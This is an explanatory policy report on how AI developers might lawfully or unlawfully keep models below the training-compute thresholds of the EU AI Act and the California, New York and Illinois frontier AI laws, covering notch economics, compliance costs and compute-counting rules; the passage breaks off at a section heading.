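# How AI developers might structure model releases to fall below regulatory thresholds

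## Which AI rules depend on a model's size or openness?

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place their heaviest duties only on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union set such a threshold in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. The EU also lightens some duties for developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence. All these rules depend on the developer's choices: how much computation to use, how to count it, how to describe the model and in what form to release it. So a developer can sometimes bring a model under a lighter rule without much changing its abilities or the harm it could do. When this is lawful, economists and lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage, a term best known from banking.

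### How developers train and release a model

The models these laws cover are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its output. For a language model, the main stage is pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of documents. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it handles a certain task or answers in a certain way. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a scoring procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. In distillation, the developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher).

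A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed. In their example, an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP, the EU's best-known threshold, would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, or 5,300 chips ten weeks. A real run needs more chips or more time, because chips do not work at their peak speed throughout.

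Engineers can also estimate total training compute from a model's design. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. When a model is this close to a threshold, what the law includes in the total can determine whether the model crosses it.

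A developer can keep a finished model inside the company, for research or to help build products. It can run the model on its own servers and let customers use it through a website or a programming interface. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is an open-weights release under any licence, even if everything else about the model remains secret. In the EU, the legal duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

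### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators wanted to regulate the models most capable of large-scale harm and leave the rest alone. Nobody can measure that danger directly, or test a model's abilities before it exists. Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a measure starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute lowers a model's error on its training task. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model is more dangerous when misused, and people also rely on it more, so its failures do more harm.

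The other arguments for a training compute threshold are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins and calculate it before release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms.

California's legislators wrote much of this reasoning into statute. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, they declare a need to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also direct the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department is to favour simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. In the same findings, the legislators acknowledge that smaller companies'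 models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need more legislation.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a rough proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of it will prove harmless and some trained with little will be dangerous. Better training methods also steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The paper cites estimates that work done after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then testing what those models can do to decide which safeguards they need. Existing laws broadly fit this advice, since crossing a threshold mostly brings duties to assess, document and report.

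### The lines in the EU AI Act

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) added an indicative threshold for training compute. As Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or audio. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its introductory page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

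Under Article 53 of the Act, providers of general-purpose models must:

- keep technical documentation on the model and its training;
- give information to businesses that build on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that meets the conditions of the open-source exemption does not have to document the model or provide information to other businesses, unless the model poses systemic risk.

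A separate threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. A model above the threshold is presumed to carry that risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

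These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure sets the maximum fine for any provider with a turnover above €500 million.

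The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left both compute thresholds unchanged. Mayer Brown's list of changes in the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, and wider relief for medium-sized firms, but no change to either threshold.

The Commission can also revise the 10^25 threshold without a new statute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Mayer Brown's survey of developments at the end of July records no update. Other parts of the Act have yet to take effect, and the European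 Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

### The lines in California, New York and Illinois

The three American states set a threshold ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws together as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law came first, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits it with inspiring the others.

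All three laws define a frontier model as a broadly adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that trains such a model or starts to. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in Europe but triggers no frontier duties in these states.

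Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. It also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as a risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the statutes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

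A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Its transparency reports must include summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. The laws differ in their deadlines and penalties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets those for New York, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets those for Illinois.

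| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for large developers | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
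| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

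Illinois added the audit requirement, the first of its kind in a state frontier law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

The penalties in the last row apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish and report, but these provisions set no fine if it doesn't. The revenue threshold therefore matters almost as much as the compute threshold. Even the largest firms face much smaller fines in California than in the EU. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California.

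The state laws have no counterpart to the EU's exemption for open models. They define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers offering the weights for download as well as paid access. New York does exempt accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research.

New York's original bill defined frontier models differently. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost (Willkie, 2025). The bill also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.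 The amended text has no clause on distillation. The amendment also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to their present level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The 10^26 figure is older than any of these statutes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to determine when developers had to notify the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047 combined the same figure with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047.

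Another executive order, issued in December 2025, pressured states to drop AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or rolled back theirs, but the order has not stopped the three frontier laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Two members of Congress have since circulated a draft with federal requirements for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

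### Efficiency, arbitrage and evasion

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it will sell in Europe. Its researchers then find that better-filtered data can produce an equally capable model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company adopts the method because it saves money. The company would have made this change even without the AI Act.

Now suppose the filtering costs more in staff time than it saves in chips. The company adopts it anyway, because a total below 10^25 spares it the systemic-risk duties. This is regulatory arbitrage. The company has broken no rule and hidden nothing, and its model is as capable as the one it first planned. It would have been evasion if the company had done the original run and reported a total of 9 × 10^24 to the Commission.

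An outsider sees the same compute total, the same model and the same test results whether a company used less compute to be efficient or to stay below a regulatory threshold. The two companies differ only in their reasons and in what each would have done without the threshold, and the evidence of that is in budgets, planning papers and the memories of staff. Using less compute than older models did doesn't reveal the motive either, because training methods keep improving and people expect new models to match older ones with less compute. Many real decisions will also have both motives, and the motive doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

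Heim and Koessler rate compute as hard to circumvent because a developer who uses less of it also makes the model less capable, and therefore less risky. They limit this claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm". More efficient techniques gradually weaken the relation, but Heim and Koessler do not count this as circumvention. That seems right for the industry on average, but it is less reassuring for a single developer near a threshold, who can choose between methods that reach the same ability with different amounts of counted compute, and can make that choice for legal reasons.

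Disclosure rules do little to distinguish developers that lawfully stay below the compute threshold from those that falsify their totals, because most disclosure duties apply only above it. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Someone who exposes a falsified total has that protection if the true figure exceeds 10^26 operations, because the employer is then a frontier developer. If the employer has lawfully kept all its models below 10^26, it is not a frontier developer, so the protection does not apply and there is no breach of the frontier law to report.

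## When would it pay a developer to stay below a threshold?

A compute threshold creates what economists call a notch, where crossing a line slightly causes a large jump in cost or duties. Models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP are practically the same product, but the EU presumes systemic risk only for the second. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objects that such a line "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them safer. How strong that incentive is depends on what compliance costs and what a developer loses by training a smaller model.

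### How economists study notches

Much of the theory comes from research on income tax. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistan, where a taxpayer who entered a higher bracket paid the higher rate on all their income, including the part below the cutoff. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 12% at 1 million rupees. Someone who earns exactly 1 million keeps 900,000, and someone above the cutoff must earn about 1,022,700 to keep as much. Nobody should choose an income in between, because earning 1 million would leave them with more money and more free time. Some people who would have earned a little over 1,022,700 will also cut back, because the extra take-home pay isn't worth the work. Economists therefore expect a gap in incomes just above this kind of cutoff, called a notch, and an unusual number of people just below it, called bunching.

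To measure bunching, a researcher has to estimate how many people would be near the cutoff without the notch. Kleven and Waseem did this using the rest of the income distribution. They counted taxpayers in income bands 100 rupees wide, fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the cutoff, and extended the curve across the bands near it. Bunching is the number of taxpayers just below the cutoff in excess of the curve. They found large, sharp bunching among the self-employed and less among wage earners. When a 2008 reform in effect removed the notches for wage earners, their bunching disappeared, which is good evidence that the notches had caused it.

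Of the taxpayers whom Kleven and Waseem would have expected to leave the range just above a notch, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed stayed. Inattention and ignorance of the tax schedule seem to explain much of this, since experienced filers were less likely to stay. An AI company that employs lawyers and plans its compute months ahead is unlikely to overlook a threshold.

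Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviewed the method's spread beyond tax, and economists have also measured bunching among banks and car models. But Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, showed that researchers cannot use the amount of bunching to estimate how strongly people respond to tax rates without making assumptions about how people differ.

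For AI models, the shortage of data is a bigger problem. Kleven and Waseem had records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025. A curve fitted to so few models would be little better than a guess. Kleven and Waseem also had to correct for taxpayers' tendency to report round numbers, and a study of AI models may need a similar correction because 10^25 is a round number.

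### What a developer gives up

Staying below a threshold pays when the cost of compliance exceeds the value of the ability given up:

K > V(planned model) − V(model at the threshold)

K is the extra cost of the duties that apply only above the threshold. V is the profit the developer expects from a model, after paying for its training but before paying K.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but could stop at 10^25. Suppose also that test loss, a measure of a model's errors on data it has not seen, follows a scaling law in which it is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Stopping early would then multiply the loss by 1.2^0.15, raising it by about 2.8%. A developer that planned 10^26 FLOP and stopped at 10^25 would multiply its loss by 10^0.15, raising it by about 41%.

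The exponent of 0.15 is a simplification, because the true figure varies with the model's design and data, and some error remains however long the training lasts. With an exponent of 0.05, the two losses would be only 0.9% and 12% higher, but the developer far above the threshold would still give up much more performance than the one close to it.

A percentage change in test loss is also a poor measure of how useful a model is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score. By its central estimate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points to the score, and the best models were improving by 0.55 points a year. Cutting the run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 therefore lowers the score by about 0.03 points, or three weeks of progress for the best models. Cutting it from 10^26 to 10^25 lowers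 the score by 0.39 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 at its release in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

Estimating the cost of staying below the threshold takes more assumptions. The European Commission estimates that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs tens of millions of euros. Suppose that it costs €50 million, that cost rises in proportion to compute, and that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of revenue. Suppose also that the developer had planned the most profitable run, which uses r times the threshold compute. Cutting the run to the threshold then reduces profit by €50 million × (r ln r − r + 1).

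| Planned run (FLOP) | Rise in test loss if cut to 10^25 | Ability lost, in frontier progress | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.8% | 3 weeks | €0.9 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | 11% | 2.5 months | €19 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | 27% | 6 months | €200 million |
| 10^26 | 41% | 8 months | €700 million |

The euro figures are illustrative, but the pattern should hold more widely. A run slightly smaller than the most profitable size earns slightly less but also costs slightly less, so profit barely changes. With a much smaller run, the lost revenue far outweighs the saving on compute. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to stay below the threshold when their most profitable size is just above it. That incentive would be weaker than the table suggests in a market where customers quickly switch to whichever model is best, because even a three-week lag could then lose a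 developer a lot of revenue.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost about €1 million, or 0.42% of the investment needed to build it. This covers five extra staff to evaluate the model for four months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the cost rises to about €1.4 million but falls to 0.07% of the investment.

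The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, published these figures as negotiations on the Act were ending, and used them to argue for stricter rules. Low figures helped its case, but it deliberately made some pessimistic assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation.

A more serious problem is that The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, not the final Act. Its total has no separate amounts for securing the model or reporting serious incidents, which the Act now requires for systemic-risk models. But it does include the cost of documentation, some of which a developer must produce whether its model is above or below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

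If K is €1 million, the break-even point in the table is a planned run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If The Future Society's figure is ten times too low, it rises only to about 1.7 × 10^25. Delay could matter more than staff costs. If the extra evaluations delayed a release by a month, that would set the model back against its rivals as much as cutting the run from 1.3 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on large computing clusters and on training runs above 10^26 operations, under an executive order by President Biden that has since been revoked. It estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). That estimate may be unreliable, because the department was defending its own proposal and US agencies have a poor record with such estimates.

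In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided the hours among 15 companies, which gives 333 hours per company. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, whose members would have had to file the reports, told the department that its total was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

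Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours for the first year. Claude's answer was 1,140, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280. Rinehart concluded that official figures tend to be too low, but for this rule two of the three answers were close to the official one. AEI used the same method for New York's RAISE Act before its 2026 amendment and got a range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At the $100 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, the top of that range would cost about $280,000. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, especially when the chatbots' makers would have to comply.

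These American figures don't include the cost of complying with the state laws as they now stand. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York dropped an annual audit requirement but added a fee that large developers must pay towards the regulator's costs. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, thinks one compliance programme could largely serve both New York and California. If so, a company that already complies in California would pay little extra in New York. Illinois will add the cost of an audit from 2028.

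Even a €1 million compliance bill would affect few decisions at the American threshold. If a 10^26 run costs ten times as much as a 10^25 run, the same calculation puts the break-even point only about 6% above the threshold. A developer planning a larger run than that would lose more in profit by staying below the threshold than it would save in compliance costs.

### Reasons to comply anyway

Some developers would gain from complying, which lowers K. A bank or hospital may want to see a model's safety evaluations before it buys access, so a developer that avoids them could lose the sale. Liability could also lower K. If a model contributes to a disaster, a court may ask what its developer did to foresee the harm, and planning documents about shrinking a training run to avoid a risk assessment would look bad. Both effects are plausible but hard to quantify.

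Many of the largest developers have also made public commitments, and a company that has praised a law would be embarrassed if it were caught designing a model to avoid it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. DeepLearning.AI's *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that EU officials promised signatories simpler compliance and greater legal certainty. Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow the code, while Meta declined. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* lists Anthropic among the signatories. In the United States, IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law.

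A company that signs a code can still keep its next model below the threshold. But if it already has a model above the threshold, it has hired the evaluators and written the procedures, so it saves less by keeping another model below. In the three American states, a large developer with one model above 10^26 operations must have a safety framework regardless of the size of its next model.

A company has more reason to stay below a threshold if its first model above it would exceed it only slightly. Investors in young companies have been less welcoming of regulation than the big developers. For example, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the burdens of California's law excessive, while Anthropic praised the law. However, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the heaviest duties in all three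 states, so it has less to gain than a large company does by staying below 10^26 operations.

### Better methods and a fixed line

Even a developer that ignores the threshold may end up below it, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

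Ho and colleagues estimate a much faster rate for recent models, about sixfold a year. They compared Llama models of different sizes, built with the same training recipe, to learn how much ability compute alone adds. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Estimates from the three Llama generations differed widely, so the plausible range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year.

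At the sixfold rate, an ability that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train takes about 8 × 10^24 a year later. A developer can therefore match a model well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk with a later one below it, even without intending to avoid the law.

Developers' growing budgets, however, push more models over the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 if recent growth in compute continues. Companies at the frontier use efficiency gains to build more capable models and stay above the threshold, while companies satisfied with last year's capabilities can get them with less compute. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, but the models below it also become more capable.

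Progress in methods also reduces what a developer gives up by deliberately staying below a threshold. At the sixfold rate, a developer can match the ability of a 1.2 × 10^25 training run with a 10^25 run about five weeks later. It would have to wait 15 months to match a 10^26 run.

A cluster of models just under 10^25 is hard to interpret, since efficiency alone will bring some models there. But efficiency gives developers no reason to avoid the range just above the threshold. If many models sat just below 10^25 and almost none between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, that gap would be better evidence of deliberate avoidance than the cluster.

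## How can the counting of compute keep a model below the line?

A developer can also get below a threshold without training a smaller model, by leaving some of the compute out of the total. Besides the main training run, developing a modern model involves trial runs, tests, models that grade other models' answers, and models that write training material (synthetic data). The AI Act bases its systemic-risk threshold on the "cumulative" compute used for training. Its preamble counts pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards that total, but leaves most of the details open.

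### What goes into the EU's total

Under the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts toward the 10^23 threshold. As a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities counts toward the 10^25 threshold.

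Pre-training and fine-tuning count under either definition. The cumulative total also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. A developer that merges models, or starts from existing weights, must add the compute that went into those weights. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

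Developers may leave out the compute they spend on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, and failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training the teacher model in distillation;
- training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and other auxiliary models;
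- recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. Recalculation adds nothing to a model's abilities, and a developer should not come closer to the threshold because it tested its model more thoroughly. The exclusion for research is harder to judge. A company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments, find a much better training method, and use it to build a model whose counted compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But the same lessons will help every model the company builds afterwards, and there is no obvious way to divide the research compute among them.

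It is not entirely clear whether the compute used to run a reward model counts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train one, but its list does not mention the compute used to run one, so the general rule probably includes it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI, points to a newer practice that is also hard to classify. The developers of Kimi K2 used models to write whole training environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. These environments shape what a model learns, but they are not clearly synthetic data.

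### Publishing data to lower the count

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the model does not adjust its weights. If the developer keeps one synthetic token in ten, it has to generate 10 trillion tokens, which takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP if the generating model also has 100 billion parameters.

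The total is then 1.04 × 10^25, and the EU presumes systemic risk. If the developer puts the synthetic dataset online, the 2 × 10^24 no longer counts and the total falls to 8.4 × 10^24, although the model is the same. This ratio of synthetic-data compute to other compute is realistic for a model that relies heavily on synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, but calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

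The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web and cannot tell who or what wrote it, but less sense for one that generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took. The annex does not specify when the data must become public or how long it must stay online, and it is unclear whether the developer must publish the nine rejected tokens along with the one it kept.

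Publishing the dataset lets competitors train on it too, so a developer would publish only if it valued the lighter duties more than exclusive use of the data. Outside researchers would also be able to inspect part of what the model learned from.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The Commission accepts any method of estimation and describes two. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. Take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips that run for 30 days at 40% utilisation, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second:

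10,000 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

The architecture method uses the formula of six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 114 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, it gives almost the same result:

6 × 1.14 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

Near a threshold, small differences in the inputs matter. At 39% utilisation, for example, the hardware estimate falls just below 10^25. The choice of peak speed matters more, because chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit peak in the formula would report about half the true total. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so this would be a mistake, or evasion if deliberate.

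The architecture formula is also an approximation. It leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a text to each other, and this computation grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and the detailed one 4.06 × 10^25. An undercount of that size would turn a true total of 1.03 × 10^25 into about 9.6 × 10^24.

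Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so an accurate estimate of their training compute counts only the active ones. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would take ten times as much. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) specified active parameters in a footnote. The final formula refers to total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for models that use all of them.

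Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A provider that can choose its method can therefore often choose between a higher and a lower figure.

### What the 30% margin allows

The provider's estimate must be, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25. At the extreme, it could report a true total of 1.3 × 10^25 as exactly 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold.

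The Commission introduced the margin because compute can be hard to estimate precisely, especially before training ends. Providers often need an early estimate because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the consultation draft with the final text by the law firm Orrick, lists the margin among the changes.

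The margin protects a provider that makes a series of defensible choices, each of which lowers the total. An outsider would find it hard to prove that such an estimate was not sincere. The margin does not entitle a provider to subtract 30% from its own calculation. A provider that calculates 1.03 × 10^25 cannot report 8.0 × 10^24, because the lower figure is not its best judgement. It must also document its method, its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

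The margin matters most to developers whose planned runs are only slightly above the threshold, since they have the most to gain from staying below it. They might not need to shrink their models if they can honestly arrive at a low estimate.

The Act has no error margin, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The court could decide that a model above 10^25 FLOP was presumed to carry systemic risk from the start, whatever its provider had estimated. Careful documentation would then help the provider in a dispute over a fine, but might not change the model's status.

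### How much should count?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, favours a narrow count. Its *Measuring Training Compute* leaves out recalculation and any model version that the developer discards. It treats models that work together but never trained together, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, as separate models. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The Forum has no rule for synthetic data, reward models or teacher models.

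The Forum is stricter than the Commission in one respect, as it accepts simplifications in the calculation only if together they change the total by less than 5%.

Erben and colleagues call their framework "inclusionary-by-default". It counts compute that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second condition matters for systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would have included less than 0.2% of the compute. The same condition covers the compute that language models use to generate their own attempts during reinforcement learning.

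The framework counts less of the compute used to generate synthetic data than the Commission's does. Erben and colleagues would leave out any dataset that other developers could reuse, whether or not it is public, although they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They would also count less compute when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule gives 10^26. They concede that developers could use their approach to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of it.

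Erben and colleagues would require both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate of compute, and would compare their geometric mean with the threshold. This would stop developers from choosing the lower estimate, but the type of average can still determine whether a model falls below the threshold. The geometric mean of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 is 1.01 × 10^25, just above the threshold. An annex to the same study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

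They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of smaller items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They argue that an error of this size rarely matters because thresholds go up in factors of ten. This is true for most models, but a developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 could leave out 19% of it and report 9.7 × 10^24.

| Compute spent on | European Commission (10^25 threshold) | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | California (SB 53) |
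|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the final model | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | No rule | Does not count if reusable | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | No rule | Does not count if reusable | Not mentioned |
| Discarded experiments | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Not mentioned |
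| Training a reward model | Does not count | No rule | Usually does not count | Not mentioned |
| Models later merged into one | Counts in full | Counts if they then train together | Shared base counts once, plus each model's own training | Not mentioned |
| Tolerance | 30% of the reported figure | Less than 5% for simplifications | No detailed tracking of items below 20% in total | None |

### The case for counting less

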